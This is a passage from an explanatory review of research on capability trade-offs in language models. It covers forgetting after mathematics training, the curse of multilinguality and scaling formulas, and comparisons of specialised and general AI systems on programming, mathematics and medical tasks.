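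Removing cybersecurity usually did less harm, but in Gemma 4, deleting the cybersecurity experts lowered the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by 9.5 points, as much as it lowered the score on cybersecurity. In the other two models, the mathematics score fell by about one point or less. Fine-tuning Gemma before deleting the experts reduced the loss in mathematics to 2.2 points, so most of the original loss was avoidable.

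These results show that researchers can partly separate a subject in a model with tens of billions of parameters. They are weaker evidence about how separable the subject could have been, because the models had already mixed it with everything else. Gradient routing from the start of training is a better test, but the largest model trained that way in these experiments had 5 billion parameters.

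## What extra training in mathematics does to other abilities

Researchers can remove a subject from a model's training to see which other abilities depend on it. They can also strengthen one ability and see what happens to the rest. They usually choose to strengthen mathematics, because a program can check the answers and developers have already trained many models heavily on it.

So far, the results depend at least as much on how researchers train the model as on which abilities they test. Training on the same mathematics problems can make a model better or worse at following instructions, depending on the method. Much of the apparent transfer to other abilities seems to come from learning to answer in the expected form.

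### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 public models that developers had trained further to reason. They used four mathematics benchmarks, four that need other kinds of reasoning, such as science and programming, and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group of benchmarks, they calculated the average relative gain:

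Δ*R* = mean of (score after training − score before) / score before

The Transferability Index compares a group's gain with the gain in mathematics:

*TI* = 100 × Δ*R*(group) / Δ*R*(mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by an average of 50% and its scores on other reasoning tasks rise by 10%, the index for those tasks is 20. If the scores on those other tasks fall by 10% instead, the index is −20.

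Developers had trained some of the models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually from a stronger model, and others by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own solutions. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine fine-tuned models with detailed results had a negative index, between −3 and −166, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models had a positive one. Other kinds of reasoning usually improved with either method.

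But the two groups of models had different starting points. All six reinforcement-learning models began as base models, which have only been pretrained. Seven of the other nine began as instruction-tuned models, which developers had already taught to follow requests. A base model often scores badly because it doesn't answer in the form a test requires, so almost any further training can help it. An instruction-tuned model has already made those gains, so further training can reverse them.

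### The same problems, two kinds of training

To compare the methods directly, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate solutions written by a larger Qwen model, after discarding those with wrong answers. They trained another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

| Test | Original model | Trained on worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
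|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |
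| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model on all 12 tests, including three that are not in the table. Training on worked solutions improved the model's mathematics almost as much but severely weakened its other abilities. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was 29 for reinforcement learning and −41 for worked solutions.

Some of these scores are poor measures of ability. CoQA accounts for 88% of the reinforcement-learning model's relative gain on tasks that need little reasoning, and without it the index would be about 5. A model that solves 60% of the MATH500 problems can presumably read a short passage, so its original score of 10 on CoQA probably reflects the form of its answers. The planning score is even more doubtful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3 for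 the same original model on the same benchmark, instead of 10.7. If that figure is closer to the truth, most of the apparent gain in planning comes from an original score that was too low.

Large losses can mislead in the same way. HaluEval accepts only "yes" or "no", so guessing should score about 50%. The model trained on worked solutions scored 2.3%, which suggests it usually failed to give a usable answer. When Huan and colleagues asked it for a resignation email, it used 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, including many repetitions of "Wait". The reinforcement-learning model used only 14. The model trained on worked solutions had apparently learned from them to write out its reasoning, and did so even in a task that didn't need it.

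The index can also exaggerate harm when mathematics improves only a little. A third copy of the model imitated solutions written without long reasoning. Its scores on the tasks that need little reasoning fell by an average of 45%, less than the 65% fall for the copy in the table. Yet its index was −250, six times as bad, because its mathematics scores rose by only 18%, while the other copy's rose by 157%.

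### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

Catastrophic forgetting happens because fine-tuning normally measures error only on the new examples, so it doesn't correct for damage to old abilities. Suppose a network has two parameters, both equal to 2. An old task requires them to add up to 4, and a new task requires twice the first plus the second to equal 8. Training on the new task alone moves them to 2.8 and 2.4, which add up to 5.2, so the network now fails the old task. The two tasks are compatible, though, because the values 4 and 0 satisfy both, and training on a mixture of the two would find those values.

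*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone eventually removes the old behaviour completely. If a fraction λ of the training examples come from the old behaviour, the best solution keeps a share λ of it.

Reinforcement learning doesn't usually mix in old examples, so it needs another explanation. The leading one comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They argue that many different sets of answers can solve a new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. They measure closeness by the KL divergence:

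KL = sum over answers of *p*(original) × ln(*p*(original) / *p*(new))

where *p* is the probability that a model gives to an answer. They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone. It had to answer with a digit, and any even digit was correct for a picture of an even one.

An invented example shows why this leaves room for different solutions. Suppose that the network sees a picture of a 4:

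| Network | Answers "4" | Answers "8" | Answers an odd digit | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After rewards for any even digit | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After imitating the label "8" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both trained networks are right 99% of the time, but the one that learned by imitating a label has moved much further from the original. Reinforcement learning makes smaller changes because it starts from answers the network already gives, whereas a label can be an answer the network almost never gave.

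In the experiment, KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the network's weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure used. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the correct labels that would move the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting.

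The researchers found the same contrast between methods when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning left its scores on six unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. In these language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning can also penalise wrong answers, which imitation cannot, so the researchers tested methods with and without penalties. They found that forgetting depended on whether the model trained on its own current answers, not on the penalties.

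Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models forgot much less during supervised fine-tuning when they wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Writing the answers only once, before training, was not enough. Smaller training steps also reduced forgetting but left the models worse at the new task. Huan's comparison used a learning rate, which controls step size, 50 times as high for worked solutions as for reinforcement learning, so part of the damage may have come from the larger steps.

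Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large change on a new task disrupts old abilities. The cause could be interference between the model's internal representations or a limit on its capacity. They also haven't tested the relationship in the largest models.

### Opposite effects in two models

Reinforcement learning can still harm other abilities. Cheng and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan's project.

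| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
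| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse, although a few of the changes were tiny. So the effect of mathematics training on another ability, such as planning, depends on the model.

It isn't clear which difference between the models matters. Qwen was a base model and Gemma was already instruction-tuned, so Qwen had more to gain from learning how to answer. Gemma also gained only two points on MATH500, so a large improvement in mathematics can't explain the changes in its other scores.

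Cheng's results for Qwen also differ from Huan's, even though the model and the problems were nearly the same. Huan and colleagues reported small gains in following instructions and spotting false answers, while Cheng and colleagues found losses of almost seven points in each. Cheng's training ran for 200 steps and Huan's for 140, which may have contributed to the difference. A single training run is weak evidence for a change of a few points.

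Individual answers show different kinds of loss. On one tool-use question, the trained Qwen model made the correct request for facts about axolotls, then invented further conversation and repeated the request, so its answer was marked wrong. It could evidently still use the tool. On a HaluEval question, the model accepted the claim that *First for Women* began publication before *Arthur's Magazine*, although the supplied text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s. This answer was in the right form, so the mistake was one of judgment.

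Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly changes which methods a model prefers. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after training, and used another language model to sort the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On this account, training would improve performance on tasks that need the methods that worked on the mathematics problems, and reduce it on tasks that need methods the model still has but uses less often. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the original model's answers to the same question, but 16 answers are too few to show that the original model could never have used it.

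### Uneven transfer between domains

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether science training helps mathematics as much as mathematics training helps science. The study trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on one domain at a time, using reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems per domain. The domains included logic problems about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and puzzles of 36 types. The results form a table like a damage table, but with gains instead of losses.

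| Domain trained | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Mathematics improved by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on, while logic and puzzles improved mainly with their own training. Training on problems about who is lying helped mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, though these problems are unlikely to have taught the model much algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that any reasoning practice made this knowledge easier to use. They think it had seen less logic and fewer puzzles, so other training had less to bring out. They didn't check the pretraining data, but their explanation fits the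 table.

Better formatting alone could explain the gain in the science column. The model began at about 10% on a four-option test, where guessing gives 25%, so many of its answers must have been unusable. After mathematics training it scored 19.6%, which is still below guessing, so the nine-point gain is not evidence that the model learned any science from mathematics.

Yang and colleagues also trained the model on two domains, one after the other. The model scored 38.3% on science after science training alone, 25.4% when mathematics training followed it, and 40.8% when mathematics training came first. A table of transfer between domains would therefore need to include the order of training.

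Mixing the domains avoided most of the losses. When trained on science, then mathematics, then logic, the model finished at 27.0% in science and 63.8% in logic. When trained on a mix of all three, it reached 40.0% and 95.4%, better than when trained on either domain alone. The model could evidently be good at both, so the lower scores came from the order of training, not from a conflict between the abilities. These results come from one small model, though, and the order may matter less in others.

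### Counting questions instead of averages

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain others. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compared answers to the same questions before and after training. They counted a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as a gain.

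Lucky guesses can also produce such changes, so the researchers subtracted the number they would expect from chance. If each question has *k* options,

expected forgetting by chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 15% of its answers have gone from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right. Chance would explain 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3%, in each direction. The average score would not show the remaining 12% of answers forgotten and 12% gained.

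Harmon and colleagues studied almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Base models trained to reason usually gained a lot in mathematics and logic and forgot little overall. Losses were moderate for general knowledge and largest for questions about culture. This pattern is plausible because practice in reasoning can help with many mathematics problems but can't restore a forgotten fact about a festival.

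Unlike Shenfeld and Huan, Harmon and colleagues found that models forgot about as much after reinforcement learning as after supervised fine-tuning. They compared finished public models with different training data, which could have hidden a difference between the methods. They also found little forgetting in the s1.1 models, which were fine-tuned on a small set of worked solutions. Huan's index for two of these models was −166 and −37 on tasks that need little reasoning. The results may be compatible, because the studies used different tests and a small gain in mathematics would make Huan's index look worse.

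Answer format can still affect item-by-item counts. Harmon and colleagues gave base models a few examples to teach them the format, but still concluded that much of the gain came from better instruction-following. Some of the losses had similar causes. Certain models trained on programming refused to choose an option by its letter when the options were numbers, or put the answer inside code.

### Evidence about shared parts

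A loss of other abilities after mathematics training is weak evidence that they compete with mathematics. Huan's two methods used the same problems and produced similar gains in mathematics, but only one seriously damaged other abilities. Unless the loss occurs whichever method researchers use, it shows only that a particular kind of training harmed those abilities.

Interpreting gains requires similar caution, because training can make an existing ability easier to use without adding to it. Programming is one of the more likely cases of real transfer. Qwen could already solve almost 30% of the programming problems, so it was often giving usable answers. Mathematics training raised its score by 11 points in Huan's experiment and six in Cheng's. This fits the finding that silencing a model's code neurons harms mathematics. But Gemma's score on the same test rose by only 0.3 points, and Qwen's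 fell when it trained on worked solutions, so shared parts may make transfer possible without guaranteeing it.

The reinforcement-learning results are better evidence that one ability can grow without much harm to others. They are weaker evidence about whether a model would run out of capacity, since 47,000 problems are very little compared with pretraining. Harmon and colleagues also tested models that developers had pretrained further on large amounts of mathematical or programming text. Gains in mathematics or programming rarely spread to other domains, and the mathematics models forgot significantly more than the others. Larger models forgot less. Limited capacity would explain this, but larger models might also be less easily disturbed by new training for some other reason.

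## Many languages sharing one model

Multilingual training is better than fine-tuning for testing whether abilities compete for capacity, because researchers can add dozens of languages, control how much text the model trains on in each, and repeat the experiment with larger models. Adding languages can make a model worse at the other languages, and the harm shrinks as the model grows, as we would expect if languages compete for capacity. But training on one language can also improve the model's performance in others, sometimes enough to cancel the harm.

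### The curse of multilinguality

*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment at Facebook. The researchers trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages raised scores, especially in languages with little text. Adding more languages beyond 15 lowered scores in every language, which the researchers called the curse of multilinguality. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

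Conneau and colleagues then made the models wider as they added languages. A wider model with 30 languages did as well as the original with 7, but an even wider one with 100 languages still did worse. They blame the remaining gap on the vocabulary, which was fixed at 150,000 tokens for all the models and so left fewer tokens for each language when there were 100.

A later experiment suggests that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. The models in *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) read text as images, so they have no token vocabulary to divide among languages. Their scores on the four original languages still fell on all five benchmarks as the researchers added languages, even though the data and compute for each language stayed the same.

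### When other languages help

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages for *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*. Each multilingual model had between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of text in a target language. To this they added up to 1 billion tokens from ten other languages, either the most similar to the target or the least similar. The target text stayed the same, so having less of it could not explain any drop in performance.

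They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that a single-language model of the same size would need to perform as well. The table shows the best average result for languages with 1 million tokens and the effect of adding 1 billion tokens to languages that already had 1 billion.

| Text in the target language | Smallest models (9 million parameters) | Largest models (46 million parameters) |
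|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | like having 12% more | like having 33% more |
| 1 billion tokens | like having 88% less | like having 63% less |

The 33% gain is equivalent to adding about 330,000 tokens of text in the target language, but it took 100 million tokens of text in similar languages. Each token in the target language was therefore about 300 times as useful as one in a similar language. Dissimilar languages gave a gain of 22%. Similar grammar seemed to matter most, and shared vocabulary and geography explained little more of the variation.

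Like the compute slowdown, this measure magnifies small differences in loss, especially for well-documented languages, because a very small model nearly stops improving long before it has been trained on a billion tokens. This effect could also explain part of the difference between 88% and 63%.

When the target language already had plenty of text, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. Capacity alone doesn't explain this, because languages with a lot in common should need less room. The similar languages may have interfered in some other way, perhaps because their patterns were close to the target's but not the same.

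### A formula for adding languages

The largest study of this trade-off is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. In 120 of these, they varied the number of languages from 4 to 50 and sampled each language equally. They fitted the results to

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β

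where *L* is the loss on one language, *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens in that language. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the third is the loss due to limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model and its training data grow. The exponents φ and ψ show how each term changes as the number of languages rises.

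The fit gave φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so doubling the number of languages increases the capacity term by about 8% (a factor of 2^0.11) and decreases the data term by about 3% (a factor of 2^(−0.04)). Adding languages leaves fewer parameters for each one, but each also needs less text of its own because the model learns something useful from the others.

Under the formula, a developer can serve *r* times as many languages at the same loss, with the least extra compute, by multiplying the parameters by *r*^(φ/α) and the tokens per language by *r*^(ψ/β). Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), in a Google post also titled *ATLAS*, put these factors at 1.18 and 0.83 for twice as many languages. The table applies them to an invented model and compares the result with training a second model for the new languages. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

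| | 10 languages | 20 languages in one model | 20 languages in two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.18 billion | 2 billion in total |
| Tokens per language | 20 billion | 16.6 billion | 20 billion |
| Total tokens | 200 billion | 332 billion | 400 billion |
| Relative training compute | 1 | 1.96 | 2 |

Compared with two separate models, the shared model has 41% fewer parameters and needs 17% less text, but it saves only 2% of the training compute. It also uses about 18% more compute per token than either smaller model. These figures assume that the second ten languages are as easy to learn as the first.

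The published factors imply that α is about 0.46 and β about 0.15. When a developer balances model size and data to get the lowest loss for the compute, the data term is therefore about three times the capacity term, so an 8% rise in the capacity term and a 3% fall in the data term almost cancel. By this formula, the original 1-billion-parameter model could serve 20 languages about as well as 10 if each language kept its 20 billion tokens. With much more text per language, the data term would be smaller, so the other languages could reduce the loss by less and competition for capacity would start to show.

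The exponents are averages, and the experiments varied which languages were included as well as how many. The sets of four contained only widely spoken languages, while the set of 50 included Bambara and Ewe, which have far less text online. Sampling every language equally means repeating the scarcer text many times, and the formula does not account for repetition. Some of the apparent harm from adding languages may therefore come from adding poorer data.

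### Which languages help which

Longpre and colleagues also measured how pairs of languages affect each other. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of one language and recorded its loss. They then trained a model of the same size on an equal mix of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

(2 × 42 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

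If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, it has trained on 42 billion in the original language, so the second language made no difference and the score is zero. If it needs 63 billion, the score is +0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

The full table covers 38 languages. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly (90 by the appendix's count) and estimated the others from what happened when they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time. Some of the clearest patterns were:

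| Language | Most helpful partners |
|---|---|
| Norwegian | Swedish, German |
| Malay | Indonesian |
| Arabic | Hebrew |
| Urdu, Pashto | None (negative scores with every other language) |

English was among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Longpre and Ebrahimi think this is because web text in these languages is plentiful, varied and of good quality. The scores therefore measure both the languages and the text available in them.

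Most pairs interfered with each other. The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different ones. On the scale above, −0.23 would mean that the bilingual model needed about 12% more text in the original language than the monolingual model. These scores are compatible with the negative ψ, because the transfer score combines any help from the second language with the competition for capacity. In larger models, the scores of interfering pairs moved closer to zero, as we would expect if capacity were part of the problem.

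How much one language helps another barely predicts how much the second helps the first. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two directions was −0.11. French and Spanish affected each other about equally, but the scores for Chinese and Farsi differed greatly between the two directions.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of languages matters. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, He, Benhaim and colleagues propose that the loss on a language family depends only on that family's share of the training data, whatever the rest consists of. When Longpre and colleagues tested this rule on new mixtures of languages, it accounted for 70% of the variation in loss. Their own formula accounted for 82% when it gave separate weights to particular languages, but only 66% when it treated all other languages alike. This suggests that the choice matters, although the simpler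 rule based on share alone is a fair approximation.

It is also unclear how much a shared script matters. In the experiment that represented text as images, adding languages in a familiar script did as much harm as adding new scripts. A shared script may help ordinary models mainly by letting languages share tokens. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* reports little evidence that similarity between languages affects how translation models scale.

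### More parameters without more computation

In an ordinary model, adding parameters also adds computation for every token, so it's hard to tell which of the two reduces the harm from extra languages. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, varied them separately by adding experts to mixture-of-experts models that send each token to only one expert per layer. They trained 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages, with 93 to 590 million parameters active for each token.

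They then compared the loss on the same 12 languages between models trained on only those languages and models trained on 200. Both groups of models were trained on the same amount of text in each of the 12.

| Experts per layer | Mean rise in loss from training on 200 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

The extra languages cut the probability of the right token by about 8% with one expert, but by just over 1% with 32. Adding parameters therefore reduced the harm without much more computation. But a model can also process different languages in different experts, so some of the improvement may come from less interference rather than more capacity.

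The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Going from 1 expert to 32 reduced the harm by an average of 83% in the main experiment. The reduction ranged from 66% to 84% across three training runs at one model size, and from only 20% to 62% on text from other sources. On two benchmarks of common sense and story endings, the extra experts improved the 200-language models less than the 12-language ones.

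Early in training, the largest models in the main experiment did better on the 12 languages if they were learning all 200, but later they did worse. With 32 experts, this reversal came after about 2.7 times as much compute. This fits the calculation from the *ATLAS* formula, in which competition appears once a model has trained on a lot of text in each language.

An average can also hide harm to particular languages. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200 without changing its size. Training with 1.92 times as much compute restored the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of them still had a higher loss than before. A model trained with 2.32 times the compute matched or improved on the original loss for all 50. The figure of 1.18 from *ATLAS* may likewise be too low for a developer who wants no language to get worse.

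### Images, speech and groups of tasks

Competition that eases with size also appears outside languages. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) studied models that learn two kinds of data together, such as speech and text. The two kinds compete if the joint model does worse than separate models trained on the same number of tokens of each, and have synergy if it does better. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, the formula has a constant for synergy and competition terms that depend on the size of the model and its training data. In outline,

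joint loss = average of the separate losses − synergy + competition

Suppose that synergy lowers the loss by 0.05 at every model size, and that competition raises it by 0.16 at 100 million parameters and by half as much with each tenfold increase in size. Joint training then raises the loss by 0.11 at 100 million parameters and by 0.03 at 1 billion, but lowers it by 0.01 at 10 billion. The 2023 paper calls the point where the two effects are equal the competition barrier.

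This result is partly built into the equation, because if synergy is constant and competition shrinks towards zero, any two kinds of data with some synergy must eventually cross the barrier. The experiments can help predict where that happens. A successor, *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), allows one kind of data to help another more than it is helped in return, much as Longpre and colleagues found with languages.

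If some tasks help one another and others compete, developers can train a few networks on compatible groups. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) tested this with computer vision tasks. According to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the researchers trained every pair of tasks together, then searched for the best division using estimates of how larger groups would perform. Estimates help because even ten tasks can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. The chosen networks consistently did better than a separate network for each task.

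When tasks worked well together, learning one first was not especially likely to help with learning another later. Fine-tuning results may therefore be a poor guide to which tasks a model should learn together. They seem to be a better guide for languages, since the fine-tuning results in *ATLAS* predicted 85% of the variation in the directly measured transfer scores.

### Does the trade-off disappear in larger models?

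There is strong evidence that languages compete within a model of fixed size once it has enough text in each. This competition appears in models with different designs and vocabularies, and adding parameters reduces it. In small models, it can begin after only a few languages. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) used one compact model to turn informal spelling into standard spelling in twelve languages. For most of them, the best version had trained on only one to four languages.

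As models grow, adding languages harms quality less but still requires the same percentage of extra parameters. In the *ATLAS* formula, a model with ten times as many parameters has about a third of the capacity loss, so an 8% increase in that loss matters less. But serving twice as many languages at the same quality with the least compute still takes 18% more parameters, which is 180 million for a 1-billion-parameter model and 18 billion for a 100-billion-parameter model. The formula can't show whether some harm would remain in a model of unlimited size, because it uses the same *L*∞ for any number of languages.

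Making a multilingual model larger can also make up for the harm from adding languages without removing the trade-off. In the experiment with text as images, a larger model trained on all the languages beat the smaller four-language model on every benchmark. But a larger four-language model might have done better still, and comparing the two larger models would show whether the extra languages did any harm at that size.

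In theory, adding languages could require much less capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity a model needs to arrange meanings consistently across languages has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 200 would then take no more additional capacity than going from 10 to 20. The proof doesn't cover everything a model must learn about each language, such as its words and grammar, and the paper still found a curse of multilinguality in practice. The neurons that serve mainly one language in trained models indicate that some of this knowledge isn't shared.

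The main evidence against the curse comes from *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. English made up 40% of the text, and increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400 did not harm performance in English. However, the other languages always shared 60 billion tokens, so the average per language fell from 2.4 billion tokens to 150 million. The experiment shows that the number of languages matters little to English when the total amount of other text is fixed, but it did not test what happens when each new language adds as much text as the existing ones. The paper attributes the curse to limited capacity and to the quality and distribution of the data.

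*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) suggests that large language models may show little degradation, but the experiment it cites also used 3-billion-parameter models. The largest models in *ATLAS* had 8 billion parameters. Dag and colleagues trained a model with 21 billion parameters, 1.15 billion of them active for each token, but they did so only to test their formula's predictions and did not train a matching model with fewer languages.

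These experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about frontier models, which are probably much larger. If the *ATLAS* curve held at 800 billion parameters, the capacity loss would be about an eighth of the loss at 8 billion, and the harm from adding languages might be too small for ordinary benchmarks to detect. But this extrapolates to a model a hundred times larger than the largest one tested. Frontier models may also use some of their extra capacity to learn much more about each language.

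## Specialised and general systems on the same tasks

If domains compete for capacity, as languages seem to, a model that learns only medicine should be better at medicine than a general model of the same size. Developers rarely build and compare two such models. In most published comparisons the general system is also larger, newer and more expensive to train, so its win doesn't show that generality helped. General systems now usually match or beat specialised ones on tasks that people do in words or code, but specialised systems are still far ahead in chess, protein folding and weather forecasting.

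### Programming contests and mathematics

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two OpenAI systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The specialised one, o1-ioi, began as the general reasoning model o1. OpenAI adapted it with more reinforcement learning on programming, then equipped it with a human-designed procedure for choosing which programs to submit.

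For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs and generated 256 random test inputs. A selection procedure grouped programs that gave the same outputs on every input and ranked the groups by a learned score and by how many tests their programs failed. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest part. For the later model o3, which had no such procedure, OpenAI collected 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce.

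| System | Submissions per problem | Score (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, programs chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, designed procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. The score of 213 came from the live contest, under the same ten-hour limit as human contestants. OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems afterwards.

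On the contest site Codeforces, the general o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised it to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the published tests raised it to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214, a total gain of 541 points from specialisation. o3 later reached 2724 without that procedure.

OpenAI concludes that reinforcement learning made the hand-designed strategies unnecessary. Some direct evidence supports this, since o3 often wrote a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one, which does part of what the strategies did. But o3 also had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi and, in the olympiad test, fresher training data. OpenAI would have had to try the strategies with o3 to find out whether they had become useless. The results show that a new general model overtook a specialised version of an older one.

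Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2025, general language models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

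The general models were a year newer and were tested on a different exam, so the effects of age and generality are again hard to separate. Not all general models do this well, either. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists the third-best of seven models at 51% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

### Medicine and finance

In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a general model fine-tuned for medicine, set records on medical exam questions. Later that year, Microsoft researchers used a prompting method called Medprompt to get similar or better results from GPT-4 without medical fine-tuning. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, the method selects relevant worked examples, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines the model's answers to the same question with the options in different orders.

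Bloomberg tried another kind of specialisation, training the 50-billion-parameter BloombergGPT from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. GPT-4 later beat it on several tests of financial language, though not all. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but it almost certainly spent far more on training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation.

Many doctors now use OpenEvidence, which *Promise or Precaution* describes as a language model that is trained on peer-reviewed medical literature and gives references with its answers. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. A later version in *Nature Medicine* used newer models, which TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized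 clinical AI in some assessments* lists as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

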